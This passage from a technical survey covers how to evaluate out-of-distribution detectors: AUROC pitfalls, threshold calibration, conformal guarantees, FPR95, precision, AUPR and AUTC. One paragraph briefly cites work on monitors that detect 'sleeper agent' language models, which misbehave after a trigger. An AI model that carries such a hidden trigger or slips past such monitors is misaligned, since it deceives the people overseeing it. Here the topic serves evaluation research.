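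Pooling can also raise AUROC. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez, 2018) shows that, for medical tests, a pooled ROC curve can lie above the curves for the separate groups when group membership is related to the disease. Suppose a detector scores all simple images between 1 and 2 and all complex images between 5 and 6, but cannot tell ID from OOD within either kind. If 90% of the ID images are simple and 90% of the OOD images are complex, the pooled AUROC is 0.90. If all the ID images are simple and all the OOD images are complex, it is 1. That AUROC correctly describes the test, but the scores of ID and OOD images of equal complexity would overlap completely.

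Whether the pooled or the separate AUROCs are more useful depends on whether the detector will use one threshold or a different one for each group. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez explain that each point on a pooled curve uses one threshold for everyone, whereas separate curves allow a different threshold for each group. If the camera records whether a photograph was taken by day or night, its user can set two thresholds and rely on the separate AUROCs. If the user sets a single threshold, only the pooled AUROC applies.

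A pooled AUROC of 1 cannot conceal a lower AUROC within or between groups. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on medical prediction, writes the overall AUROC as a weighted average of the AUROCs within and between groups. In the example with simple and complex images, that average is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75. It can equal 1 only if every term is 1, including the AUROC for simple OOD images against complex ID images.

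One threshold can also work for several OOD sets that each give a perfect AUROC, provided that every test uses the same ID images and the same score, with higher values indicating OOD. Every OOD score then exceeds the highest ID score, so counting only scores above that value as OOD separates all the tested sets from the ID images. This would fail if the researchers had reversed the score for one of the OOD sets, because that set's original scores would lie below the ID scores.

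### Scores that nearly touch

Scores can have no overlap at all and still leave very little room for a threshold. The margin is the distance between the highest ID score and the lowest OOD score. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated nine detectors in three rows of three, with AUROCs that agree to four decimals within each row:

| AUROC | What the scores look like |
|---|---|
| 1 | One detector leaves a wide gap between ID and OOD scores, while another leaves almost none |
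| Above 0.95 | One detector changes sharply between many false alarms and many misses, while another allows a wider choice of threshold |
| Almost 0.85 | One detector spreads its ID scores evenly over the whole range, while the other two separate most inputs at a threshold of about 0.4 |

In the first row, they would prefer the detector with the wide gap, because a small change of threshold would make the other perform badly. The standard metrics they examined did not distinguish between the two. In the last row, the detector with evenly spread ID scores had the fewest misses of the three at a false-positive rate of 5%. Detectors with wide separation score better on their proposed metric, AUTC, and a detector from the middle row scores worst.

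ID and OOD scores separated by a small gap can appear to overlap in a plot. If the highest ID score is 0.61 and the lowest OOD score is 0.62, the AUROC is exactly 1, but a histogram with bins 0.05 wide puts both scores in the same bin, and a smoothed curve blurs them together.

Whether a margin is too narrow depends on how much scores shift in use. A diffusion-based detector usually gives different scores when it scores the same image twice, because the noise is random. If the two scores typically differ by 0.05 and the margin is 0.01, a second run on the same test images could put some pairs in the wrong order. New camera settings or a retrained model can also shift scores.

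Rescaling can make the same margin look much wider. Suppose ID scores go up to 0.98 and OOD scores start at 0.99. The margin is 0.01, but if we convert each score s to log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), it becomes 0.70. The detector is no more robust, because any disturbance that lifts an ID score from 0.98 to above 0.99 still makes it overlap with the OOD scores after the conversion. AUTC requires scores between 0 and 1, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that it changes when the scores are transformed.

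The margin also depends on the number of test inputs, because larger samples contain more extreme scores. If the scores follow two normal distributions with equal spread and means eight standard deviations apart, the average margin is 3.0 standard deviations with 100 inputs from each, but only 0.3 with 10,000 from each. The detector and the slight overlap between the underlying distributions are the same in both tests.

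A wide margin helps only if the threshold falls inside it. In the sepsis test, healthy people scored at most 0.142 and patients at least 0.419. Kolev and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, which lies above that margin. It missed 2 of the 28 patients despite the perfect AUROC.

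## Setting one threshold and testing it on unseen data

A user has to choose a threshold before knowing which OOD inputs will arrive. ID data are usually available by then, so the user can at least control the false-positive rate. The procedure has five steps:

1. Hold out some ID inputs that the model did not train on, and score them.
2. Choose a tolerable false-positive rate, such as 1%.
3. Set the threshold at the score that 1% of the held-out inputs reach or exceed.
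4. Freeze the threshold.
5. At that threshold, measure the true-positive rate on every OOD set and the false-positive rate on fresh ID inputs.

The threshold must be set on held-out inputs rather than training inputs, because generative models tend to fit the images they trained on better than new ones. In an experiment by Serrà and colleagues, when a new CIFAR-10 image was paired with a training image, the new one got the higher OOD score 62% of the time. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 1% of training images would flag 2.9% of new ones. The ID inputs in the last step must also be different from those used to set the threshold, which was chosen so that 1% of the held-out inputs reach it.

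This procedure controls false alarms but not misses. A detector that scores inputs at random would still flag 1% of ID inputs, but it would miss 99% of OOD inputs.

### Sampling error

With 1,000 held-out inputs and a target of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. A different 1,000 inputs would give a slightly different threshold and so a different false-positive rate. The standard deviation of that rate is about √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000), or 0.3 percentage points. The table shows how it depends on the number of held-out inputs and the target:

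| Held-out ID inputs | Target FPR | Threshold | Standard deviation of FPR | FPR in nine cases out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | Highest score | 1.0 points | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10th highest | 0.3 points | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100th highest | 0.1 points | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Highest score | 0.1 points | 0.005% to 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10th highest | 0.03 points | 0.05% to 0.16% |

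The error relative to the target depends on how many held-out inputs reach the threshold. A target of 0.1% therefore needs ten times as many held-out inputs as a target of 1% for the same relative precision.

Measuring the false-positive rate on 1,000 fresh inputs adds a second error, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The two errors combined have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so a measured rate of 1.5% would not be unusual when the target is 1%.

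### What a conformal guarantee promises

*Conformal* methods give this procedure a formal guarantee. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, convert an input's score s(x) into a p-value by comparing it with n held-out ID scores:

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector flags x if p(x) is at most the target rate. Suppose the target rate is 1% and nine of 1,000 held-out inputs score at least as high as x. Then p(x) = 10/1,001, just under 1%, and the detector flags x. If ten score that high, p(x) = 11/1,001, about 1.1%, and the detector accepts x.

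The detector is guaranteed to flag a new ID input with a probability of at most 1% if that input and the 1,000 held-out inputs are *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the 1,001 inputs is equally likely. The new input's score is then equally likely to take any rank, and the detector flags it only if it ranks in the top ten. This guarantee holds for any model and any score, however poor, and the scores don't have to be normally distributed.

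This probability is an average over all the held-out sets a user might have drawn. To show how the false-positive rate varies between sets, Novello and colleagues split 530,000 extra SVHN images into 53 sets of 10,000. They calibrated on each set with a target of 10% and measured the rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted Beta distribution, which here has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

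By the same theory, if the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 held-out scores, the false-positive rate has a 46% chance of exceeding the 1% target. Using the fifth-highest score instead lowers that chance to 2.9% and the average false-positive rate to 0.5%. It also lowers the true-positive rate, from 50% to 40% for a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and normally distributed scores of equal spread.

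Novello and colleagues use a stronger correction that covers all thresholds at once. They applied it to 18 classifier-based detectors, with 99% confidence that no false-positive rate was underestimated, and most of the AUROCs fell by one to two percentage points.

A p-value of 3% does not mean that an input has a 3% chance of being ID. *phepy* (Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues, 2026) tested an autoencoder-based detector on data about airborne particles. The detector had an AUROC of 1 but gave low confidence even to inputs that were clearly ID. The paper defines confidence as the share of validation inputs that look at least as unusual, which is nearly the same as a p-value. Low values are therefore expected, because the p-values of ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of them fall below 0.5 even if the detector is perfect.

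### Two-sided thresholds

Likelihood scores often need two thresholds, because a model can give OOD images unusually low or high likelihoods. To keep false positives at 1%, a user can set the thresholds so that 0.5% of held-out likelihoods fall below the lower one and 0.5% fall above the upper one.

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues instead uses one threshold on the distance from the average log-likelihood. If the ID likelihoods are skewed, most of its false alarms fall in the longer tail, whereas separate thresholds divide them equally between the two tails.

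At the same false-positive rate, a two-sided rule catches fewer OOD inputs than a one-sided rule on the side that the one-sided rule covers. For normally distributed scores with equal spread and an AUROC of 0.99, the true-positive rate at 1% false positives falls from 83% to 76%. But the two-sided rule also catches 76% of OOD inputs whose scores lie equally far out on the other side, where the one-sided rule would catch almost none.

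The same idea applies to reconstruction errors. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, noticed that an autoencoder's errors were similar for most ID images but could be too high or too low for OOD images. Their detector became more accurate when it flagged images whose errors were far from a central value in either direction.

The user has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided rule before seeing the OOD test data.

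### Calibrating a flow-based detector

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, calibrate a generative detector called SITN on ID data. SITN uses a continuous normalizing flow, which transforms an image into noise gradually instead of through a fixed number of layers. If the flow is accurate, an ID image becomes 3,072 numbers that look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A single image therefore provides enough numbers for a statistical test. SITN computes two statistics:

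- The *Anderson–Darling statistic* compares the sorted numbers with a standard normal distribution. It is high if their mean, spread or shape is wrong.
- The *coefficient of variation of the power spectrum* measures how unevenly the numbers' variation is spread over different frequencies. It is about 1 for independent noise and higher if the numbers are still correlated.

SITN converts each statistic into the share of held-out ID images with an equal or lower value, and uses the larger share as its score. Because an image can get a high score from either statistic, a threshold of 0.99 would flag more than 1% of ID images. If the two statistics were independent, it would flag about 2% (1 − 0.99²).

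To correct this, Bomatter and colleagues split the held-out images in half. They use one half to convert the statistics into shares and the other to set the threshold on the combined score. On CIFAR-10 test images, the resulting false-positive rates were close to the targets, while the uncorrected score missed them.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. With 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, a target of 1% and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees only that the false-positive rate is below about 16%. The conformal argument gives a tighter result. Once the first 2,500 images have fixed the score, the other 2,500 are an ordinary held-out set, so the false-positive rate has a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, ignoring ties.

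Bomatter and colleagues point out that nobody can control the miss rate without making assumptions about the OOD data. They report that SITN, with CIFAR-10 as ID, has an AUROC of 0.946 against SVHN and 0.671 against CelebA. They do not report how many OOD images it catches at the calibrated threshold. If the ID and OOD scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would catch 48% of the SVHN images and 4% of the CelebA images.

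### Thresholds fitted to OOD data

The false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95% depends on a threshold set using the positive class. If a paper treats OOD inputs as positive, that threshold comes from the OOD test images and differs between OOD sets. A deployed detector usually has one threshold, and its user does not have those images.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured the difference this makes for ODIN and SNGP, the two classifier-based detectors discussed earlier. Neither is a generative model, but the problem is the same for any score. They compared three ways to set the threshold:

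- Fit it to each OOD test set, so that the miss rate equals the false-positive rate.
- Fix it so that it flags 5% of CIFAR-10 test images.
- Fit it to CIFAR-100, then use it unchanged on the other OOD sets.

The table shows the share of OOD images that each detector missed:

| Detector | OOD data | Fitted to this OOD set | Fixed at 5% FPR | Fitted to CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | TinyImageNet | 4.7% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
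| ODIN | SVHN | 18.5% | 50.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP | TinyImageNet | 8.4% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| SNGP | SVHN | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.8% |

ODIN's AUROC against SVHN is 0.899 regardless of the threshold. But it misses 18.5% of SVHN images with a threshold fitted to SVHN, and 50.9% with a threshold fixed at 5% false positives.

The fitted threshold is lower, so it misses fewer SVHN house numbers but also flags 18.5% of CIFAR-10 images. On 10,000 familiar photographs a day, that would be 1,850 false alarms instead of 500. A user might accept the extra false alarms, but could not find this threshold without the SVHN images. The threshold fitted to TinyImageNet is much higher and flags only 4.7% of CIFAR-10 images, so no single threshold produces both of ODIN's results in the first column.

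Fitting the threshold to CIFAR-100 reduces misses but raises the false-positive rate to 19.6% for ODIN and 16.2% for SNGP. CIFAR-100 images are hard to tell from CIFAR-10 images, so balancing the two kinds of error requires a low threshold. An easier validation set would have led to a higher threshold, with fewer false positives and more misses. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues accept either ID data or a separate OOD set for choosing the threshold, as long as it stays the same for every test set. With ID data, the user at least knows roughly how many false positives to expect.

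In a broader test, Shafaei and colleagues fitted each detector to separate the ID data from one OOD dataset, then measured its accuracy with a different OOD dataset. They did this for 308 combinations of one ID and two OOD datasets, weighting ID and OOD inputs equally so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A classifier trained directly to separate ID images from the first OOD dataset was almost perfect on those datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% with the new OOD dataset. Detectors with more freedom to adapt to the first OOD dataset generally lost the most accuracy. One of the two generative detectors tested, a threshold on PixelCNN++'s likelihood, did worse than guessing in some settings. The other, a threshold on an autoencoder's reconstruction error, was almost perfect when the ID images were handwritten digits, but much less accurate when they were more complex.

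### A new camera

A threshold set correctly on ID data can stop working if the scores shift. Suppose a wildlife camera's detector has an AUROC of 0.99, and its scores are normally distributed with equal spread for ID and OOD photographs. Its threshold flags 1% of photographs of familiar species. A new camera then raises all scores, ID and OOD, by half a standard deviation.

The order of the scores does not change, so the AUROC is still 0.99. But the threshold was 2.33 standard deviations above the average ID score and is now only 1.83 above it, so the false-positive rate rises to 3.4%. The table shows the effect of other shifts:

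| Shift in all scores | AUROC | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 standard deviations | 0.99 | 0.2% | 68% |
| None | 0.99 | 1.0% | 83% |
| +0.5 standard deviations | 0.99 | 3.4% | 93% |
| +1 standard deviation | 0.99 | 9.2% | 98% |

If the detector processes 10,000 photographs of familiar species a day, a shift of +0.5 raises daily false alarms from 100 to about 340. A shift of −0.5 is harder to notice because the detector raises fewer alarms, even though its miss rate grows from 17% to 32%.

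The conformal guarantee no longer applies, because photographs from the old and new cameras are not exchangeable. To restore it, the owner has to set a new threshold using photographs of familiar species from the new camera. The owner can't reliably detect the problem from the share of photographs flagged. The detector flags 3.4% of the new camera's photographs if they all show familiar species, but it would also have flagged 3.4% of the old camera's photographs if 2.9% of them had shown new species.

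*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) sets its threshold on held-out ID data and advises recalibrating only if the ID task changes significantly, as in a severe domain shift. That advice may be too lax, because in the camera example the number of false alarms more than triples even though the old and new ID scores still overlap by 80%.

A shift may or may not change AUROC, depending on which test images it affects. *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026), which tests defect detectors for manufactured objects, uses one protocol that alters only the normal images and another that alters both normal and defective ones. In the camera example, shifting only the ID scores would lower AUROC to 0.976, while shifting both the ID and OOD scores leaves it at 0.99.

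Changes in lighting can do more than shift all scores equally. MVTec AD 2, a collection of industrial photographs for finding defects, has one hidden test set with the same lighting as the training images and another with a mixture of familiar and new lighting. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that the mixed lighting reduced the AU-PRO of MSFlow, a normalizing flow, by 51.1%. AU-PRO measures how well a detector locates defects over a range of thresholds, so recalibrating the threshold alone would not repair the loss.

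*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compared lighting conditions in the same collection using a reconstruction-based detector. For one version of the model, the AUROC fell by 6.7 percentage points under one kind of altered lighting but by only 0.2 points under another. Each AUROC compares only images taken under the same lighting, so the smaller drop does not show that a fixed threshold would still work. The results are also noisy because there were only 4 to 12 normal images for each object and lighting condition.

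### Recent tests with fixed thresholds

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 test a generative detector at a threshold fixed in advance. Bomatter and colleagues check the false-positive rate but not the true-positive rate. The MVTec AD 2 challenge comes closer, because entrants must decide which pixels are defective without seeing the labels of the hidden test sets. Entrants submit their results to a server, which calculates the scores (*SuperADD*, 2026).

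The main score is F1, which combines the share of flagged pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that the detector flags. *RoBiS* (2025) reports an F1 of 51.0% with familiar lighting and 46.5% with mixed lighting, well ahead of seven earlier methods, including MSFlow.

The July 2026 benchmark *OOD-RL-Bench* tests eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander. For eight of the nine faults, the detector with the highest AUROC also has the lowest false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. The exception is a fault that changes the lander's motion only when its main engine fires. The detector with the highest AUROC on this fault, 0.636, is PEDM, which predicts the distribution of the lander's next state and gives a high score when the actual state is far from its predictions. PEDM's false-positive rate is 87.6%, while a detector based on time-series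 statistics has a lower rate, 76.4%, despite an AUROC of only 0.489.

Even when the same detector ranks first on both measures, similar AUROCs can come with very different false-positive rates. For a stuck engine control, the best detector has an AUROC of 0.919 and a false-positive rate of 50.9%. For a fault that exaggerates all of the lander's movements, the best detector has an AUROC of 0.927 and a false-positive rate of 17.0%.

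These false-positive rates come from thresholds fitted to the faulty runs. The benchmark also sets thresholds using only normal runs and measures how long each detector takes to raise an alarm after a fault begins. If no alarm occurs, it records the longest possible delay, 334 steps.

| Fault | Detector | AUROC | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All movements exaggerated | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 steps |
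| All movements exaggerated | Time-series statistics | 0.899 | 27 steps |
| Gradually worsening movements | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 steps |
| Gradually worsening movements | Time-series statistics | 0.799 | 81 steps |

PEDM has the highest average AUROC of the eight detectors and the longest average detection delay, 272 steps. Part of the delay comes from its stricter threshold, which is the highest score on held-out normal data, while most of the others use a high percentile. Short delays can also be misleading, because a detector that constantly raises false alarms would flag every fault immediately.

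*ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) follows the full procedure for a different task, detecting AI-generated music. Oh chose each detector's threshold on 166 calibration tracks, allowing at most 5% false positives on human-made music, and applied it unchanged to 579 test tracks. One detector, CLAM, gave some human-made tracks its maximum score of 1, so its threshold had to be above 1 and it flagged nothing.

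With its threshold set to allow at most 5% false positives on 45 human-made calibration tracks, a detector published by the music service Deezer had a false-positive rate of 7.2% on the test tracks. Sampling error could explain the excess, because the calibration set was so small. But the rate was 2.0% for music from one source and 21.1% for music from another, even though both sources were in the calibration data. The 5% limit applied to the two sources together, so low scores on one allowed many false alarms on the other.

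## What to report beside AUROC

At a fixed threshold, two numbers describe a detector's errors on a test set: the share of ID inputs it flags and the share of OOD inputs it misses. AUROC doesn't determine either number, so papers also report other measures, each of which can mislead in a different way.

### FPR at 95% TPR

With OOD as the positive class, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) is the share of ID inputs that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) report it in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* because catching nearly all anomalies with few false alarms can be valuable in practice.

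The FPR at 95% TPR can separate detectors that have similar AUROCs. Hendrycks et al. trained image classifiers to be less confident on a large collection of unrelated images. The resulting detectors had an average AUROC of 0.922 with TinyImageNet as ID and 0.906 with Places365, a collection of scene photographs. But the FPR was 14.0% for TinyImageNet and 28.2% for Places365.

In papers that treat ID as positive, FPR at 95% TPR means the share of OOD inputs missed when 5% of ID inputs are falsely flagged. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) avoids confusion between the two conventions by treating OOD as positive and reporting TPR at 5% FPR, which is one minus that miss rate.

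According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers on OOD detection cite one another but switch between the two versions without saying so. Both were still in use in May 2026, when *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treated ID inputs as the positive class and *What Information Matters?* (2026) treated OOD inputs as the positive class.

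*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, calls OOD the positive class but measures the FPR when the detector classifies 95% of ID data correctly. Taken literally, this would give every detector an FPR of 5%. The reported averages range from 12% to 93%, so they must measure something else, probably the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as ID.

The two versions of FPR at 95% TPR agree if ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with equal spread, because the two curves are mirror images. They can differ widely for other distributions. Suppose a detector scores 10% of ID inputs above every OOD input and the other 90% below every OOD input, for an AUROC of 0.90. With OOD as positive, the detector has to flag 10% of ID inputs to catch 95% of OOD inputs, so the FPR is 10%. With ID as positive, it needs a threshold above every OOD score to accept 95% of ID inputs. That threshold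 also accepts every OOD input, so the FPR is 100%.

A paper can make its reported error rate clear by describing it in words, such as "the share of OOD images missed when the detector flags 5% of ID images".

A poor result can come from the test data as well as the detector. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) measured how closely a vision-language model matched images with class names. A threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet photographs also accepted 93.7% to 99.3% of the images from the usual OOD collections. The paper points out that images with different labels do not necessarily look different.

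### TPR at a low FPR

A user who can tolerate few false alarms needs to know what fraction of OOD inputs the detector catches at an FPR of 1% or 0.1%. The best-known argument for reporting this number comes from privacy research on *membership inference attacks*, which try to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

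They found a similar problem in a real attack, which classifies an example as training data if the model's error on it is low. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time on average. But for the 1% of images with the lowest errors, where it was most confident, it was right only 48% of the time. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was 0%.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, together with an ROC curve on logarithmic axes. FPRs below 1% take up a hundredth of the width of an ordinary axis, but three fifths of a logarithmic axis from 0.001% to 100%. Some later work on privacy attacks has adopted this approach. *LeakBoost* (2026) treats the TPR at low FPR and the partial AUROC as its main results and the full AUROC as supplementary.

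A forum post, *PSA*, also urges researchers to report the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5% for classifiers that detect misaligned behaviour in language models. It discusses an Anthropic blog post that reported AUROCs of about 0.97 to 0.99 for detecting "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger makes them misbehave. Readers could estimate the TPR at an FPR of 1% from the blog post's graphs, but not at 0.1%.

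The privacy argument applies to OOD detection only in its concern about false alarms, which can easily outnumber correct detections when OOD inputs are rare. The rest doesn't apply because a privacy attack succeeds if it exposes a few people, while a detector that reliably catches 0.1% of OOD inputs and guesses about the others is almost useless.

A low FPR is the wrong target if misses are much more harmful than false alarms. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is OOD and that a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, perhaps because a doctor can dismiss a false alarm in seconds but a miss could lead to a wrong diagnosis. The table shows the errors per million inputs for a detector with an AUROC of 0.99, whose scores are normally distributed with the same variance for in-distribution and OOD inputs. The harm of a false alarm is set to 1.

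| FPR | OOD inputs missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 49,950 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 168 | 9,990 | 178,000 |
| 0.1% | 421 | 999 | 422,000 |

An FPR of 5% is almost exactly the best choice here. An FPR of 0.1% would cost more than four times as much.

### Precision and the base rate

*Precision* is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. If π is the base rate, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

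The same detector, with an AUROC of 0.99, has a TPR of 83.2% at an FPR of 1%. If 1,000 of a million inputs are OOD, it catches about 832 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 ID inputs, which gives 9,990 false alarms. Its precision is 832/(832 + 9,990), or 7.7%, so about 12 of every 13 alarms are false.

Precision changes greatly with the base rate, even though the detector and the threshold stay the same:

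| Share of inputs that are OOD | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 46% | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.7% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 5.5% |

Raising the threshold improves precision, but the detector then misses more OOD inputs. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, this detector can reach 50% precision only by missing half of the OOD inputs.

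The first row is typical of benchmarks, which often use equal numbers of ID and OOD images. A precision of 98.8% on such a benchmark would mislead a user who rarely meets OOD inputs. If the base rate in actual use is unknown, a paper can report the expected precision for several plausible base rates.

### Area under the precision-recall curve

The *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall (another name for the TPR) as the threshold changes. The area under it, AUPR, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the base rate, and a detector that guesses at random has an AUPR equal to the base rate.

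In the example with eight scores, lowering the threshold catches the OOD inputs at 8, 7, 5 and 4 in turn. The precision at these points is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, with an average of 0.89. If we replace each ID input with a hundred copies, AUROC stays at 0.875, but the last two precisions fall to 3/103 and 4/104, which lowers the average to 0.52.

*What Information Matters?* recommends AUPR when OOD inputs are rare, because AUROC can then make a detector look better than it is. AUPR helps only if OOD inputs are about as rare in the test set as they are in practice. If ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with equal variance and AUROC is 0.99, AUPR is about 0.99 when there are equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, but about 0.51 when one input in 1,000 is OOD.

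Published results for one simple detector show how much AUPR can depend on the ratio of OOD to ID images in the test set. The detector flags an image when a classifier's highest class probability is low. With CIFAR-10 as ID and one OOD image for every five ID images, Hendrycks and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.893 and an AUPR of 0.592. *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2023) used equal numbers of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. For one version of the classifier, it reported almost the same AUROC, 0.894, but an AUPR of 0.883. The OOD images were different, but most of the gap in AUPR probably comes from the ratio.

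AUPR also depends on which class is positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* reports both versions, as AUPR-In and AUPR-Out, while *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, treats ID as positive. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, random scores give an AUPR of 0.999 with ID as positive.

Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR to precision and recall because the base rate is often unknown. A reader can compute precision at any base rate from a TPR and an FPR, but cannot convert an AUPR from one base rate to another.

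### Overlap and histograms

Overlap does not show which group scores higher, so an overlap of zero can come from a perfect detector or a completely inverted one.

The measured overlap also depends on the width of the histogram bins. Suppose ID and OOD scores are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the true overlap is 100%. With 500 scores from each group and 10,000 bins, few bins contain scores from both groups, and the measured overlap is only about 5%. With a single bin, the measured overlap is 100% whatever the scores. A paper that reports overlap should therefore state the bin width or smoothing method.

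Histograms show details of a distribution's shape that a single number doesn't, including long tails and separate clusters. They are easiest to compare if they use the same bins and horizontal axis for every test set, with the threshold marked.

A linear vertical axis can hide the tail of a histogram that matters most. Suppose a histogram shows the scores of 10,000 ID images, and its tallest bar contains 1,000 images and is ten centimetres high. A bar of five images would be half a millimetre high, but twenty such bars would contain 1% of the ID images. A logarithmic vertical axis makes these small bars visible.

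Separate histograms for each OOD set can also show what a detector responds to. MDSEns, the best detector in *OpenMIBOOD*, compares an image with the training images using features from several layers of a classifier. Its average AUROC was 0.961 on the benchmark's more difficult OOD sets. On the benchmark's microscope images, it separated ID images almost perfectly from a set with a different cell type, species, scanner and institution, but did much worse on a set that differed only in cell type. The paper concludes that the detector's strong results depend heavily on low-level differences, which the average AUROC would not have revealed.

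### AUTC

AUTC, the metric that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed to reward wide separation between ID and OOD scores, is short for "area under the threshold curve". For scores between 0 and 1, if FPR(t) is the false-positive rate at threshold t and FNR(t) is the share of OOD inputs missed, then

AUTC = ½ ∫₀¹ FPR(t) dt + ½ ∫₀¹ FNR(t) dt

Lower values are better. The formula depends only on the means of the two distributions, although it appears to take their whole shape into account.

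To see why, consider an ID input with score s. The detector flags it at every threshold below s, so it contributes s to the first integral. Averaging over all ID inputs gives the mean ID score, m_id. The detector misses an OOD input with score s at every threshold from s to 1, so that input contributes 1 − s to the second integral. The average over OOD inputs is 1 − m_ood, where m_ood is the mean OOD score. Therefore

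AUTC = ½ [1 − (m_ood − m_id)]

AUTC therefore ignores the spread of the scores, as two simple detectors show:

| Detector | AUROC | AUTC |
|---|---|---|
| Scores every ID input 0.45 and every OOD input 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Scores 80% of ID inputs 0 and the rest 1, and 80% of OOD inputs 1 and the rest 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the first row makes no errors, while the other misclassifies 20% of each group. Yet AUTC ranks the less accurate detector far ahead. That ranking makes sense only if a user expects the scores to shift by 0.05 or more, because such a shift would make the first detector's narrow gap useless at that threshold.

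Negative log-likelihoods and reconstruction errors have no upper limit, so researchers have to rescale them before computing AUTC. The OOD detection library pytorch-ood does this by subtracting the lowest score in the test and dividing by the range (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*).

The example on pytorch-ood's *AUTC* page uses 9,000 ID scores between 0 and 1 and 1,000 OOD scores. AUTC is 0.165 when the OOD scores lie between 2 and 3, and 0.045 when they lie between 10 and 11. AUROC is 1 in both cases. The AUTC formula gives nearly the same values, 0.167 and 0.045.

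A single extreme score can change AUTC far more than that. If one of the 1,000 OOD scores between 2 and 3 were 100 instead, the rescaling would push all the other scores close to zero. AUTC would rise from 0.167 to 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected from random scores, although AUROC would still be 1.

Converting scores to percentiles avoids the problem with extreme scores, but it also discards their scale, which is the source of any information AUTC adds to AUROC. If we replace each score with the share of ID scores below it, the mean ID score becomes ½ and the mean OOD score becomes the AUROC, ignoring ties. The formula then gives AUTC = ¾ − ½ AUROC, so AUTC can be calculated from AUROC alone.

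AUTC is therefore most useful for comparing detectors whose scores share a meaningful scale, such as probabilities.

### How much results vary between experiments

A single training run can give a misleading ranking of detectors, whichever measures a paper reports. Szyc and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 classifier ten times with different random seeds, then tested seven detectors that use the classifier's outputs or internal features. The classifier's accuracy barely changed, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. But the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector against SVHN varied by 50 points, and the detector's rank among the seven ranged from first to last.

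The AUROC of an energy-based detector on the same pair also depended on how the training images were altered, ranging from 0.291 to 0.935 across six ways of altering them. Choosing a different random sample of 10,000 SVHN images changed the AUROC by only about one point. A confidence interval based only on resampling the test images would therefore miss most of the uncertainty.

Szyc and colleagues recommend training several times, reporting confidence intervals and describing every relevant detail of the experiment. They acknowledge that retraining large models is expensive.

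Even after averaging over training runs, AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR can rank detectors differently. Over the ten seeds, Szyc and colleagues found that the detector that uses the classifier's highest probability had the best average AUROC against SVHN, 0.858, while a detector based on the local density of features averaged 0.830. But the density-based detector had the lower FPR at 95% TPR, 62.3% compared with 74.5%.

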